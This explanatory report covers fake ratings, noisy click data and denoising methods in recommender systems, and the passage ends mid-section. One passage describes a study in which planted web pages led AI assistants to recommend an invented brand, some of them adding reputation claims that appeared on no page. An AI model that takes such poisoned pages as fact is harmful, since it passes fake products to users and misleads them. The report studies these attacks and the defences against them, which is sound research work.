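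This assumes that people read what they approve. In Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), Meta's executives acknowledge that people asked to approve every small action may start doing so reflexively. Muse therefore asks about more sensitive actions and goes ahead with lower-risk tasks that the user has already authorised. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s Dots explained*, when Dots research something that nobody assigned, OpenAI lets them read from connected apps but not send messages or control a browser, so a misread clue shouldn't lead directly to an order.

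A mistaken order can also affect later recommendations, because it enters the customer's history as a false-positive interaction unless the shop marks it as an error.

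## How does deliberate manipulation differ from accidental noise?

Customers make mistaken orders independently of one another, so across many customers these errors partly cancel. A seller who wants more recommendations can plant many false records that all favour the same product. Suppose an item has 20 ratings that average 3.0 stars. Five false five-star ratings raise the average to (60 + 25) / 25 = 3.4. If five people choose their ratings at random instead, those ratings are as likely to be too low as too high, and the average typically moves by only 0.13 stars.

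The gap between the effects of deliberate and random ratings widens as the number of ratings grows, as it does between chosen and random changes to an image. Adding 500 false five-star ratings to an item with 2,000 ratings raises its average from 3.0 to 3.4, while 500 random ratings typically move it by 0.013. An attacker also picks the target, and a new or obscure product is much easier to promote than one with 20,000 ratings, where five false ratings would add only 0.0005 stars.

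### Fake profiles since 2002

In collaborative filtering, a fake account can shift an item's average rating. If the account's other ratings resemble a real user's, the model may also use its high rating of the target item to predict that user's opinion. Cheng and colleagues trace research on these attacks to a 2002 paper by O'Mahony and colleagues. Early methods built fake accounts by fixed rules, which made them easy both to produce and to recognise. Later methods used optimisation and neural networks to make the accounts more effective and harder to spot.

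*Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering Systems* (Yan and Van Roy, 2009) describes an early incident in which manipulation led Amazon to recommend a sex manual for gay men to people who had viewed a spiritual guide by a well-known Christian evangelist. The motive is more often money. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2018 BBC report that false reviews could affect £23 billion of spending by British customers.

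Detectors flag accounts whose rating patterns differ from those of genuine users. *Detecting Abnormal Profiles in Collaborative Filtering Recommender Systems* (2015) notes that detectors also flagged some genuine accounts and performed worst when the attack was small. Part of the reason is that a small attack leaves fewer fake accounts to catch, while the number of genuine accounts wrongly flagged stays about the same. Suppose a detector catches 90% of fake accounts and wrongly flags 2% of genuine ones. If 1,000 of a service's 10,000 accounts are fake, it flags 900 fake accounts and 180 genuine ones. If only 100 are fake, it flags 90 fake accounts and 198 genuine ones, so most of the flagged accounts are genuine.

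Cheng and colleagues cite an experiment in which deliberately chosen noise hurt a matrix factorisation model more than random noise did. Recent surveys agree that fake profiles can change recommendations, but are less clear about how well detection works in practice. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems* (2024) reviews 48 papers on attacks and 46 on defences. But *Attacks and Detections in Recommender Systems* (Feng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) finds that researchers have not systematically matched defences to types of attack, and that few detection methods deal with real, unlabelled data. A high detection rate on fakes that researchers made themselves is weak evidence of how many real ones get through.

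### Made-up brands on real web pages

Some assistants search the web before recommending a product, so a manipulator can influence them without creating accounts in the recommender's own data. In March 2026, a programme on China Central Television exposed businesses that planted fake reviews online and got an invented brand into the top recommendations of Chinese AI assistants within hours. Luo and Chen (2026), in *One Polluted Page Is Enough*, built a benchmark called FORGE to measure how easily this happens, and tested 12 language models on 225 real products in 15 categories.

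For each product, Luo and Chen saved ten pages from a real web search. They replaced the main brand on some pages with an invented one, left everything else unchanged, and asked each model for recommendations. In 275 checks with unaltered pages, no model named the invented brand. With the top three pages altered, individual models recommended it in 13.3% to 73.8% of cases, with an average of 42.7%. The larger Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended the invented brand about three times as often as the smaller Gemini 3 Flash.

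A single altered page worked in up to 27% of cases when it was at the top of the results, but in only 1% to 4% when it was in any lower position. These single-page tests covered six models with downloadable weights and 45 digital products, such as phones and home appliances. Digital products had the lowest rates in the three-page test, so a single page might work more often for other types of product. The top position is also the easiest to reach, because over half of the top pages came from forums, blogs and similar sites where anyone can post.

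The models were most vulnerable in markets where they had little settled knowledge. With three altered pages, the average rate was 82% for restaurants and 23% for phones and computers. Luo and Chen also asked models for brands without giving them any web pages. Rates were higher in categories where the models' answers differed more (the correlation between agreement and the rate was −0.65).

*In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) reports a similar pattern when a small Llama model checked facts against retrieved passages. The model accepted the falsehood in 0.4% of cases with no corrupted passages, 35.7% with one, 54.0% with two and 72.0% with three.

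### Why reasoning and scepticism didn't help

Luo and Chen ran two of the models with and without extended reasoning. Reasoning raised the share of fake recommendations by 18 percentage points for Qwen3.5-9B and 9 points for GLM-4.6V-Flash. They suggest that reasoning over false evidence tends to lead a model to accept it. Answers that recommended the invented brand also contained 1.5 to 11 times as many phrases about its popularity as other answers. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, praised an invented screen protector with claims about its reputation that appeared nowhere in the altered pages.

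Longer reasoning may make models better at rejecting an invented brand. When models mentioned the brand but rejected it, their reasoning was about six times as long as when they recommended it. But they may have written more because they already doubted the brand.

Luo and Chen then tested four defences against three altered pages.

| Defence | Effect on fake recommendations | Cost |
|---|---|---|
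| Tell the model to be wary of unfamiliar brands | Rose by 10.5 points on average | Made the problem worse, by 24 points for closed models |
| Allow only brands the model would name without web pages | Fell by 95% | Lost 68% of genuine recommendations |
| Allow only brands that appear on at least four of the ten pages | Fell by 90% | Lost 63% of genuine recommendations |
| Put editorial pages first and user-written pages last | Fell by 17% | Lost no genuine recommendations |

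The warning seems to have backfired by making models consider a brand they would otherwise have ignored. The four-page rule is weaker than it looks because the attack altered only three pages, and an attacker who altered a fourth could pass it.

Reordering the pages may work better in practice than it did in this test. Luo and Chen counted only about a third of the top three pages as user-written, so the test also altered many editorial and shop pages, which outsiders can't freely edit. A real attacker's pages would more often be among those the defence moves to the bottom.

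### A limit on the damage

Attackers can adapt to a detector once they know how it works. Some researchers therefore look for guarantees that hold whatever the false records contain, as long as there are not too many of them. Yan and Van Roy proved one for what they call linear algorithms. If a linear algorithm learns from two groups of users together, the probabilities it gives to complete sets of ratings are the weighted average of those it would learn from each group alone. Suppose a fraction r of the users are fake, and a real user rates n products. Then

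average distortion ≤ (1/n) × ln(1 / (1 − r)).

Distortion here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. It compares the predictions made with and without the fake users, and is averaged over the real user's n products.

The algorithm gives a weight of 1 − r to what it learned from honest users, where r is the fraction of users who are fake. So whatever ratings the fake users submit, the probability it gives to any series of ratings is at least 1 − r times what it would have been without them. This limits the total distortion over a series of n ratings to ln(1 / (1 − r)), or 0.105 if 10% of users are fake. The average distortion per rating is at most that limit divided by n.

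For predictions of like or dislike, the average loss of accuracy is at most the square root of half the distortion. The table gives this limit in percentage points.

| Products the user has rated | 1% fake users | 10% fake users | 50% fake users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.1 | 13.3 | 34.0 |
| 21 | 1.5 | 5.0 | 12.8 |
| 100 | 0.7 | 2.3 | 5.9 |

If 10% of users are fake and a user has rated 21 products, a system that would otherwise be right 80% of the time would still be right at least 75% of the time. Yan and Van Roy suggest that a service could secure this by asking new users to rate 21 products before it recommends anything. However, the theorem covers the average over those 21 products, not the next product. Fake users could imitate honest ones on every product except one and concentrate the whole distortion there, and the limit for a single prediction is a loss of 23 percentage points.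 Yan and Van Roy acknowledge that they can't guarantee the result for any particular product, which is usually what a dishonest seller cares about.

They tested the idea on Netflix ratings of 500 films, with fake users making up 10% to 50% of the data. The linear algorithm stayed within the limit, while a method that looks for the most similar users far exceeded it. They describe the accuracy of their algorithms, which they had not tried to maximise, as reasonable but not competitive with Netflix's own.

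*PORE* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2023) offers a guarantee against fake users that applies to any recommender algorithm. The method trains many models, each on a random subset of users, and recommends the items that get the most votes. For a dataset of 943 users, each subset has 200 by default. About half of the subsets contain no fake users if three join, but only 9% if ten join.

Without an attack, voting has little effect on accuracy. The share of the ten recommended films that matched a user's hidden ratings rose from 33.1% to 33.3% on the smaller of two film datasets and fell from 27.0% to 26.3% on the larger. The main drawback is the amount of computation, because voting uses 100,000 models by default.

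PORE's guarantee is weak. *Node-aware Bi-smoothing* (2023) tested PORE on the 943 users with a different split of the data. The share of correct recommendations was 20.3% with no fake users, but PORE could guarantee only 5.6% with three, 3.8% with five and 1.5% with ten. These are worst cases, and a real attack might do much less harm. The paper's own method raises the guarantee for three fake users to 8.1%, assuming that each rates at most ten films. PORE's guarantee also covers only attacks meant to make recommendations worse in general. Jia and colleagues leave attacks that promote a chosen item to future work.

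*With Argus Eyes* (2026) describes a similar approach for assistants that read web pages. RobustRAG processes retrieved passages separately before combining the results, so a false passage can't influence how the model reads the others.

### When an honest user looks fake

Some defences against planted data also reduce the effects of natural noise. PORE's voting is a form of bagging, which Adomavicius and Zhang had found makes rating predictions more stable. Reducing natural noise can also limit how much attackers can change a result. Suppose a service uses the median rating. If an item's 20 honest ratings are five 2s, ten 3s and five 4s, adding five false 5s leaves the median at 3. If the honest ratings are spread evenly from 1 to 5, the same five false ratings raise the median from 3 to 4.

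Most methods target only manipulation or only natural noise. Zhang and colleagues list detection, adversarial training and certified training as defences against attacks, and a separate group of methods, including denoising, for natural noise. A fraud detector would not help the aunt whose nephew plays cartoon songs, because her account is genuine, and removing it would delete her jazz as well. A filter that removes out-of-character records may miss a fake account whose ratings were designed to look typical.

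The two aims conflict when an honest person has unusual tastes. *Securing Recommender System via Cooperative Training* (2024) states that filtering out most fake data inevitably removes normal data too. If the service deletes the ratings of the few people who love an obscure kind of film, its recommendations get worse for those people. Yan and Van Roy's theorem doesn't cover them either, because it assumes that a user's ratings follow the patterns learned from other honest users. The rule that allowed only brands the model already recognized has the same fault, because it rejects honest new brands along with invented ones.

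Adversarial training prepares a model for small worst-case changes without deleting any users. But *Improving the Shortest Plank* (2024) points out that a level of protection that suits most users is too weak for the most vulnerable, and argues for adjusting that level for each user.

*Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems* (Christiano, 2016) proposes a system for deciding which other users to deal with, and proves that it works even if most users are malicious. The guarantee holds for every group of honest users at once, including groups with incompatible tastes, so in principle people with unusual tastes need not lose out. It also limits the damage from each "malicious or incompetent user", so the system doesn't have to distinguish deliberate bad records from accidental ones.

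*Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* (Resnick and Sami, 2008) describes a system in which people gain influence over someone's recommendations only as their ratings prove useful in predicting that person's opinions. This caps the total immediate damage that a given number of fake accounts can do, but it also discards useful information from honest newcomers.

Resnick and Sami proved that any system that caps the damage from fake accounts must, in the worst case, lose some information from honest raters, because a well-informed newcomer looks much like someone rating at random until they have rated many items. The information lost from each honest rater grows with the logarithm of the number of fake accounts the system must withstand. If the cap on damage stays at 1 unit, preparing for 10,000 fakes instead of 100 doubles the loss. A system designed to withstand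 an unlimited number would have to ignore everyone's ratings.

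## Can noisy records be filtered out or trained around?

Denoising means finding records that are probably noise and removing them or giving them less weight. Honest mistakes are as hard to filter as fake accounts. If an aunt plays songs for her nephew, for example, nothing in her history marks which songs those were. A service can ask the user again to get new evidence. Otherwise it has to rely on its existing records and an assumption about what noise looks like.

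### Asking again

*Rate it Again* (Amatriain et al., 2009) proposed asking users to rate films a second time. If single ratings are off by half a star at random, the average of two is typically off by 0.5 / √2 ≈ 0.35 stars. If the two ratings are far apart, the service can ask a third time or ignore both.

Each request to re-rate an item takes up the user's time, so it makes sense to ask only where an error would do the most harm. In the one-factor model, correcting a two-star mistake moves the predictions by 0.5 stars for a user with three ratings, but hardly at all for a user with 100. Re-rating can't correct a consistent error, such as Dev's extra star for foreign films, and it has no direct equivalent for plays and clicks. The closest is a control like Spotify's button for excluding a playlist, which helps only if people use it.

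Other filters look for ratings that don't fit the usual pattern for the user and the item. Hawat and colleagues describe a family of rules that class users as critical, average or generous raters, and items as weakly, averagely or strongly liked. If a generous rater gives a strongly liked film 1 star, the rule flags the rating as noise. The rating may be a slip, but the person may really dislike the film. In Hawat and colleagues' own system, several filters vote on each rating, and a combination of machine learning models handles the ratings with unclear votes.

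### Dropping what fits badly

*Denoising Implicit Feedback for Recommendation* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2020) introduced the best-known approach for clicks and plays, which uses the loss, the penalty that training tries to reduce. If a model gives a recorded play a probability p, the loss for that play is −ln p, so plays with low predicted probabilities have high losses.

The method relies on networks learning common patterns before they memorise exceptions. Wang and colleagues trained a neural recommender on Adressa, the news dataset in which a click counts as a false positive if the reader left within ten seconds. During the first 1,000 updates, the false positives had clearly higher losses than the other clicks. By the end of training, the two groups had about the same losses because the network had fitted both.

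Here are five invented plays from the aunt's history. The "pull", 1 − p, is how strongly a play pushes the model to raise its score for that song. The last column multiplies the pull by p, a simple way to give less weight to records the model fits badly.

| Play | Probability p | Loss | Pull | Pull after reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jazz standard | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Jazz ballad | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
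| Bebop track | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Cartoon song, for her nephew | 0.30 | 1.20 | 0.70 | 0.21 |
| Finnish tango, which she loves | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.90 | 0.09 |

The truncated version of the method (T-CE) ignores the records with the highest losses. If it drops one record in five, it drops the tango, which is a real preference, and keeps the cartoon song, which is the only noise. The cartoon song has the lower loss because many other people play it, and popular songs tend to get higher scores. Dropping two records would remove both. The reweighted version (R-CE) keeps every record, but here it cuts the tango's influence on training by 90% and the cartoon song's by only 70%.

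At the start of training, all the predictions are poor and the losses carry little information, so T-CE begins by dropping nothing. After T updates it drops a share

ε(T) = min(αT, ε_max)

of the records in each batch. With α = 0.0001 and a maximum of 0.2, it would drop 10% after 1,000 updates and 20% from the 2,000th onwards.

Researchers call a record like the tango a hard example because it is correct but difficult for the model to fit. Song, Chao and Liu (2026) observe in *Hard vs. Noise* that hard examples and noise produce similar patterns in training, including high losses, and that hard examples are vital for learning what people like. A model that learned only from easy records would recommend more of what it already predicted well.

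### A second model's opinion

Another method, DeCA, trains two different models and compares their predictions. It assumes that the predictions will differ more for noisy records than for records of real preferences. If the models give the jazz ballad probabilities of 0.90 and 0.85 but the cartoon song 0.60 and 0.10, the cartoon song is more likely to be noise.

The tango could easily produce the same disagreement, since neither model was trained on data from many people like the aunt. Two models can also disagree for reasons unrelated to the record, as copies of one recommender did when Betello and colleagues changed only the random seed. The second model also adds to memory use. *From Entity Reliability to Clean Feedback* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeCA uses roughly three to four times as much memory as ordinary training.

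A language model can assess records differently because it can use background knowledge about the items. Song and colleagues use one to turn descriptions into lists of numbers, which show how closely a user and an item match in meaning, and to infer which items would logically suit the user. The model might link the tango to the aunt's jazz albums because they share a pianist, a connection the loss rule couldn't detect.

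Language models also produce false connections. To limit the damage, Song and colleagues randomly remove links between users and items and train the recommender to reach similar results from the different versions, so that no single doubtful link has much effect. But judging whether a play makes sense doesn't establish whether the person enjoyed it. A language model would probably accept a ballad that the aunt put on and hated, and it might reject a cartoon song she came to love.

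### Six methods in 73 combinations

To test how much these methods help, Zeng and colleagues examined 12 papers and selected six methods from four of them: T-CE, R-CE, DeCA, a version of DeCA with pretrained models, DCF and UDT. DCF drops some suspicious records and relabels others. UDT models a user's willingness to choose an item separately from the act of choosing it, and checks each for uncertainty and inconsistency.

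They excluded two other papers partly because of their evaluation methods. One assessed its method directly on the test data, and the other used clean validation data, which a service with noisy records wouldn't have.

They applied the methods to four recommenders. GMF is a form of matrix factorisation, and NeuMF adds a neural network to it. CDAE learns to restore a user's history from a deliberately damaged copy. LightGCN passes information along the links between users and items. There were seven methods, including ordinary training, and three datasets (MovieLens-100K, Adressa and Yelp), which made 84 possible combinations. DeCA needed too much memory for Yelp and DCF was difficult to combine with CDAE, which left 73.

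The training and validation data contained false positives, but the test data did not. The table shows NDCG@20. The last column is for ordinary training with a change to the validation data, explained below.

| Dataset | Recommender | Ordinary training | Best denoising method | Ordinary training, trimmed validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens | GMF | 0.0738 | 0.0794 (R-CE) | 0.0826 |
| MovieLens | NeuMF | 0.0728 | 0.0816 (R-CE) | 0.0823 |
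| MovieLens | CDAE | 0.0727 | 0.0791 (R-CE) | 0.0801 |
| MovieLens | LightGCN | 0.0858 | 0.0907 (T-CE) | 0.0915 |
| Adressa | GMF | 0.1233 | 0.1234 (T-CE) | 0.1148 |
| Adressa | NeuMF | 0.1746 | 0.1809 (DeCA) | 0.1734 |
| Adressa | CDAE | 0.1776 | 0.1818 (UDT) | 0.1776 |
| Adressa | LightGCN | 0.1281 | 0.1299 (UDT) | 0.1171 |
| Yelp | GMF | 0.0245 | 0.0316 (DCF) | 0.0240 |
| Yelp | NeuMF | 0.0201 | 0.0271 (DCF) | 0.0192 |
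| Yelp | CDAE | 0.0323 | 0.0400 (UDT) | 0.0322 |
| Yelp | LightGCN | 0.0302 | 0.0321 (DCF) | 0.0311 |

The fourth column makes denoising look better than it is, because it lists the best method for each case, chosen after the test results were known. Five different methods appear in it, and none of the six methods tested beat ordinary training every time. DCF did best for three recommenders on Yelp, but on MovieLens it was worse than ordinary training for all three recommenders that could use it. Small differences may also be due to chance, because each combination was run only three times on MovieLens and Adressa and twice on Yelp.

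DCF's gains are largest on Yelp, where it improved GMF's score by 29%, from 0.0245 to 0.0316. However, CDAE scored 0.0323 with ordinary training, so a developer using GMF could have gained slightly more by switching to CDAE than by using DCF. CDAE was allowed up to 500 passes through the data, though, compared with 50 for GMF.

Denoising sometimes made NeuMF much less accurate. On MovieLens, DeCA cut its Recall@20 from 0.1179 to 0.0198. On Adressa, R-CE cut it from 0.3119 to 0.1132, although R-CE had been the best denoising method for NeuMF on MovieLens. R-CE likely failed on Adressa because about 61% of the clicks there count as false positives, whereas Wang and colleagues assume, in a footnote, that false positives are a minority. If most of the records are noise, a network that learns the most common patterns first may learn the noise first, leaving the real preferences with high losses.

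A perfect filter would have helped a lot on this dataset. When Wang and colleagues used the reading times to remove every false positive before training, NeuMF's Recall@20 rose from 0.3081 to 0.4040. The best denoising method in Zeng and colleagues' test raised it from 0.3119 to 0.3140, a gain about 2% as large. The comparison is approximate because the experiments differed in details.

### Choosing a model with noisy data

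Noise can also affect the choice of model after filtering. During training, a developer saves several versions of the model and keeps the one with the lowest loss on the validation data, a set of records held back for this purpose. If those records are noisy, the version that fits them best may not be the one that best predicts what people like.

In this invented example, the later version has learned to predict clicks on misleading headlines, at some cost to its predictions of real preferences.

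| Version | Loss on real preferences | Loss on false positives | Average loss if 16% are false | Average loss if 61% are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 0.4 | 1.6 | 0.59 | 1.13 |
| Later | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.63 | 0.72 |

The earlier version performs better on clean test data in both cases. With 16% false positives, roughly the share in MovieLens and Yelp, it also has the lower validation loss. With 61%, as in Adressa, the later version has the lower validation loss.

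Zeng and colleagues found mismatches like this in almost every setting. When they trained GMF with R-CE on Adressa, test accuracy kept falling, but the validation loss began to improve after 30 passes as the model fitted the noise. Every method got worse on Adressa as training went on, so the final score depended largely on when training stopped.

The remedy was to remove the 20% of validation records with the highest losses and use the rest to choose a version of an ordinarily trained model. On MovieLens, this raised GMF's NDCG@20 from 0.0738 to 0.0826. This approach outperformed the best of the six denoising methods for all four recommenders on that dataset.

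The same change didn't help on Adressa. Even if every record it removed were a false positive, false positives would still make up (60.7 − 20) / 80 = 51% of the remaining records. On Yelp, where the share of false positives is almost the same as on MovieLens, the change improved NDCG@20 only for LightGCN, so that share can't fully explain the results. Trimming the validation data relies on the same assumption as the loss rule, so it may remove the aunt's tango from the data used to choose a model, even though the tango stays in the training data.

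The length of training also matters. Many earlier papers allowed at most ten passes through the data, partly because the validation loss started to rise early. Zeng and colleagues found that models stopped this soon had not finished learning, except on the Adressa dataset. They also recommend checking the model once per pass instead of every few hundred updates. Accuracy fluctuates early in training, so frequent checks make it easier to stop at a chance peak and credit the denoising method for it.

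### Who decides which records are clean?

The clean test set depends on the rule that defined the noise, because the researchers removed every record that the rule labelled a false positive. On MovieLens and Yelp, a method can therefore score well only by predicting films and restaurants that people rated 3 or higher. The methods don't see the ratings during training, so they can't simply copy the rule. But the rule's errors carry over to the test set, which can, for example, exclude a quick but satisfying read on Adressa.

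Papers on denoising usually begin with accidental clicks, but under this rule a test on MovieLens measures whether a method can find films that people chose and then disliked. It provides little evidence of whether the method can find misclicks or songs played for a nephew.

Papers differ on which ratings count as noise. Liu and colleagues count ratings of 3 or lower, which makes 338,746 (48%) of their 706,391 MovieLens-1M records false positives. Zeng and colleagues' rule treats a 3-star rating as a real preference. Yet the two papers give the same count for Yelp, 260,581 false positives out of 1,672,520 records. Unless the Yelp data has no 3-star ratings, at least one of the papers describes its rule incorrectly.

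Researchers can avoid the problem by adding noise deliberately, since they then know which records are false. But random additions are probably easier to detect than real noise. A randomly chosen song usually has nothing to do with the listener's other music, whereas a person who clicks on a misleading headline was at least interested in the subject.

### The newer methods

Researchers who propose newer methods agree that the older ones are unreliable, and argue that better assumptions would solve the problem. Liu and colleagues found that R-CE, T-CE and DeCA, when used with GMF, all did worse than ordinary training on each of three datasets. They suggest that dropping high-loss records throws away informative ones.

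Their own method, EARD, gives every record a weight based on the rank of its loss instead of dropping any. Among the aunt's five plays, the jazz standard would get a weight of 1, the next three 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and the tango 0.2. EARD then multiplies this by a weight for the user and a weight for the item, each of which is lower when that user's or item's average loss is higher. The reasoning is that some users click on almost anything, and some items attract clicks with misleading titles.

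EARD raised GMF's Recall@50 from 0.397 to 0.434 on MovieLens-1M and from 0.102 to 0.138 on Yelp, though UDT reached 0.135 on Yelp. Weights for users may worsen recommendations for people with unusual tastes. If the aunt liked many obscure kinds of music, her average loss would be high, and EARD would reduce the weight of everything she played.

*ANCHOR* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) creates labelled noise, because real data doesn't show which records are noise. A language model reads the histories of about 1,000 users and writes a profile of each. A recommender then offers each simulated user a list of items, and the language model picks some for reasons unrelated to lasting taste: a misclick, curiosity, a catchy title, popularity, or a high position in the list. It also picks items that look suitable but would disappoint the user, and it makes these harder to detect after seeing which ones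 the filter caught.

A smaller model learns to tell these invented choices from the recorded ones, using the item descriptions and the patterns of who chose what. It then filters the whole dataset, so the service doesn't have to run a language model on every click. The table shows Recall@10 for LightGCN.

| Training data | DBbook2014 (books) | Book-Crossing (books) | MovieLens-1M (films) |
|---|---|---|---|
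| Unfiltered | 0.214 | 0.067 | 0.156 |
| Filtered by ANCHOR | 0.251 | 0.108 | 0.202 |
| Filtered by a version trained on random items in place of the simulated choices | 0.196 | 0.054 | 0.144 |

In the last row, the filter trained on random items did worse than no filter, which shows how much the method depends on realistic simulation. Li and colleagues also label every recorded choice as clean, including the real noise they want to find, so the filter may learn partly to separate what a language model would pick from what people pick.

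The evaluation of ANCHOR doesn't use ratings to label preferences, which avoids an arbitrary cutoff. But the test data then include everything people chose, even films they disliked. A higher score therefore shows that ANCHOR predicts choices better, which may not mean that people like the results more.

The two papers also contradict each other about the older methods. With GMF on MovieLens-1M, Li and colleagues found that DeCA raised Recall@20 by 3%, while Liu and colleagues found that it lowered Recall@50 by 31%. Liu and colleagues tested on clean data, where successful denoising should help more, so the difference in test sets doesn't readily explain the result. Such comparisons depend heavily on how well the researchers configure each competing method, and a gain over a badly configured one is weak evidence. Zeng and colleagues' comparison included neither of the new methods.

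### Training a model to undo noise

A developer can also leave noisy records in place and train a model that is less sensitive to them. Zhang and colleagues list two families of such methods. Regularisation adds a penalty that limits the effect of noisy records. Self-supervised learning includes models like CDAE, which are trained to restore damaged histories.

Diffusion models, best known for generating images, take the idea of restoring damaged data further. A program adds random noise to an example in many small steps until nothing recognisable remains, and the model learns to reverse the steps. Several research groups have applied this method to recommenders, reasoning that a user's history is already a corrupted version of their preferences.

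In *Diffusion Recommender Models and the Illusion of Progress* (2025), Benigni, Ferrari Dacrema and Jannach tried to reproduce four such papers from SIGIR, a leading conference on search and recommendation. They repeated each experiment ten times where possible and compared the results with 18 older methods, trying up to 50 settings for each method. The work took the equivalent of 1.87 years of computing.

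One of the tests measured the effect of natural noise directly. The DiffRec paper, the earliest of the four, had introduced a clean version of a book dataset, containing only ratings of 4 and 5, and a noisy version with lower ratings added to the training and validation data. Both versions had the same test data. ItemKNN, which recommends items similar to those a user has already chosen, is at least 25 years old. SLIM learns similarities between items with a linear model, and iALS is the matrix factorisation method that Hu and colleagues used for television. The scores are NDCG@10.

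| Method | Clean training data | Noisy training data | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ItemKNN | 0.0743 | 0.0554 | −25% |
| SLIM | 0.0707 | 0.0528 | −25% |
| iALS | 0.0387 | 0.0303 | −22% |
| DiffRec | 0.0450 | 0.0333 | −26% |

DiffRec lost about as much accuracy as the simple methods, so learning to remove artificial noise did not visibly protect it from natural noise. DDRM, another of the four, was designed specifically to denoise. Its best published score on the noisy data was 0.0313, but the repeat runs averaged only 0.0139.

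Some of the models also varied widely from run to run. A model called GiffCF averaged an NDCG@10 of 0.084 on MovieLens-1M, with a standard deviation of 0.012. The original paper reported 0.096 and stated that its authors used the test data to choose the model's settings. When Benigni and colleagues chose the settings without the test data, the average fell to 0.071.

The published version, *Diffusion Recommender Models and the Illusion of Progress* (Benigni and Ferrari Dacrema, 2026), covers nine algorithms from the four papers and reports that only 25% of the results were fully reproducible. An overview of the journal issue, *ACM TORS Volume 4, Issue 3* (2026), reports that for each of the four papers, at least one older method did as well or better once properly tuned. Benigni and colleagues used the original settings for most of the diffusion models and did not search for better ones,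 so they don't rule out that further tuning could help.

They also doubt that the technique suits the task. A diffusion model for images starts from pure noise, but a recommender that erased a user's history would have nothing personal to work with. The models in the four papers therefore added only a little noise, often in ten steps or fewer. That noise is random, whereas much of what looks like noise in a user's history comes from habits and from the way the service presents its items, so a model trained to remove random errors wouldn't learn to discount songs that a nephew asks for every Saturday.

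## What does the fragility look like in services people use?

The aunt could tell the service she doesn't want cartoon songs. Many services have a button for this, and researchers don't need access to the model or its data to test whether the button works.

### Telling YouTube to stop

*Does This Button Work?* (Ricks and McCrosky, 2022) is a study of YouTube's feedback buttons by Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser. Volunteers installed a browser extension that randomly assigned them to one of six groups (Mozilla, *Quantitative study*). For five groups, the extension added a "Stop Recommending" button to each YouTube recommendation. In four of these groups, the button sent YouTube one of its own feedback signals, and in the fifth, a control group, it did nothing. The sixth group had no added button.

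The analysis covered 22,722 people from December 2021 to June 2022, and 6,147 of them rejected at least one video. Research assistants compared rejected videos with later recommendations and called a recommendation bad if it resembled a video the same person had rejected. The reductions below come from *Does this button work?*, Mozilla's summary of the results. The rates come from Tubefilter (2022), except the last rate, which is calculated here.

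| Signal sent to YouTube | Bad recommendations | Reduction against control |
|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 39% | |
| Not interested | 35% | 11% |
| Dislike | 35% | 12% |
| Remove from watch history | 28% | 29% |
| Don't recommend channel | about 22% | 43% |

Tubefilter describes the 39% as a share of participants, but Mozilla's rate is a share of video pairs. The rate covers only pairs with a high risk of being similar, so it doesn't measure how often ordinary YouTube recommendations are bad.

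YouTube disputed the standard, saying in a statement quoted by 9to5Google that it deliberately designed its controls not to filter out whole topics or viewpoints. Mozilla also accepts that a single click perhaps shouldn't suppress a topic permanently.

These users had stated an objection, so stray clicks can't be the main reason for the remaining bad recommendations. But their objections were ambiguous, because someone who rejects a video may dislike the topic or the presenter, or may have already seen it. The instruction about channels was the least ambiguous and worked best, but videos from a blocked channel could still appear, according to MIT Technology Review (2022).

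### The same button, pressed forty times

*How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (Liu, Wu and Resnick, 2023) reports a very different result from 139 automated accounts. Each account watched 40 videos on one of four political or religious topics, then used a single method 40 times to try to remove that topic from its recommendations. Watching the videos raised the topic's share of the top ten homepage recommendations from 2–11% to 20–37%.

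Clicking "Not interested" then removed 88% of those recommendations on average. Deleting videos from the watch history removed 77%, and blocking channels removed 49%. No method significantly affected the recommendations shown beside a video.

"Not interested" was therefore the best method in Liu and colleagues' study and the worst in Mozilla's experiment. Repetition probably explains part of the difference, since Mozilla's volunteers rejected only about five videos each. The software also stopped watching the topic, while a volunteer might reject one video and watch a similar one the next day. And Mozilla counted recommendations shown beside videos, where Liu and colleagues found that none of the buttons worked. The 88% figure is imprecise because each combination of method and topic produced only 50 homepage recommendations.

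Many people never send such signals. In a survey that Liu and colleagues adjusted to represent adult YouTube users in the US, 44% didn't know that the "Not interested" button existed, and only 35% knew they could block a channel. *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (2025) reports that about 29% of users in a dataset from Kuaishou, a Chinese video service, gave negative feedback on at least one video. The service had to infer the other users' dislikes from their behaviour.

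### Copied accounts on TikTok

In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave several TikTok accounts the same viewing history. They recorded the messages the app sends to report what an account has watched, then resent them from new accounts. These accounts could then behave differently, which showed how each choice affected the feed.

An account searched for cooking videos, watched 25 of them and then watched every cooking video in its feed. Cooking soon made up 44.5% of that feed, compared with 8.5% for an account that skipped everything. In a separate test, copies of a cooking account each went through another 200 videos, with two accounts for each behaviour.

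| Response to cooking videos | Cooking videos in the feed |
|---|---|
| Watch them | 30.5% |
| Skip them | 16% |
| Watch them, then mark "Not interested" | 4.75% |

The accounts in the last row watched each cooking video before rejecting it, so pressing the button affected recommendations more than watching did. The true shares are probably somewhat higher, because the language model that labelled the videos missed about a fifth of the cooking ones in a check against human labels.

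Kaplan and colleagues then ran 15 trials on cooking, fitness and sports betting. In ten of them, "Not interested" reduced the topic's presence significantly more than skipping did. Some accounts then went back to watching the topic while their copies went on rejecting it. The researchers call the topic's return a relapse, and it happened in 11 of the 15 trials after skipping and in 5 after "Not interested".

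A relapse isn't necessarily a mistake, since someone who starts watching cooking videos again may have changed their mind about them. But the same responsiveness harms a person trying to give up betting. The accounts watched every video on the topic, so the experiment doesn't show whether one accidental viewing would bring the topic back.

### Skips and automatic plays

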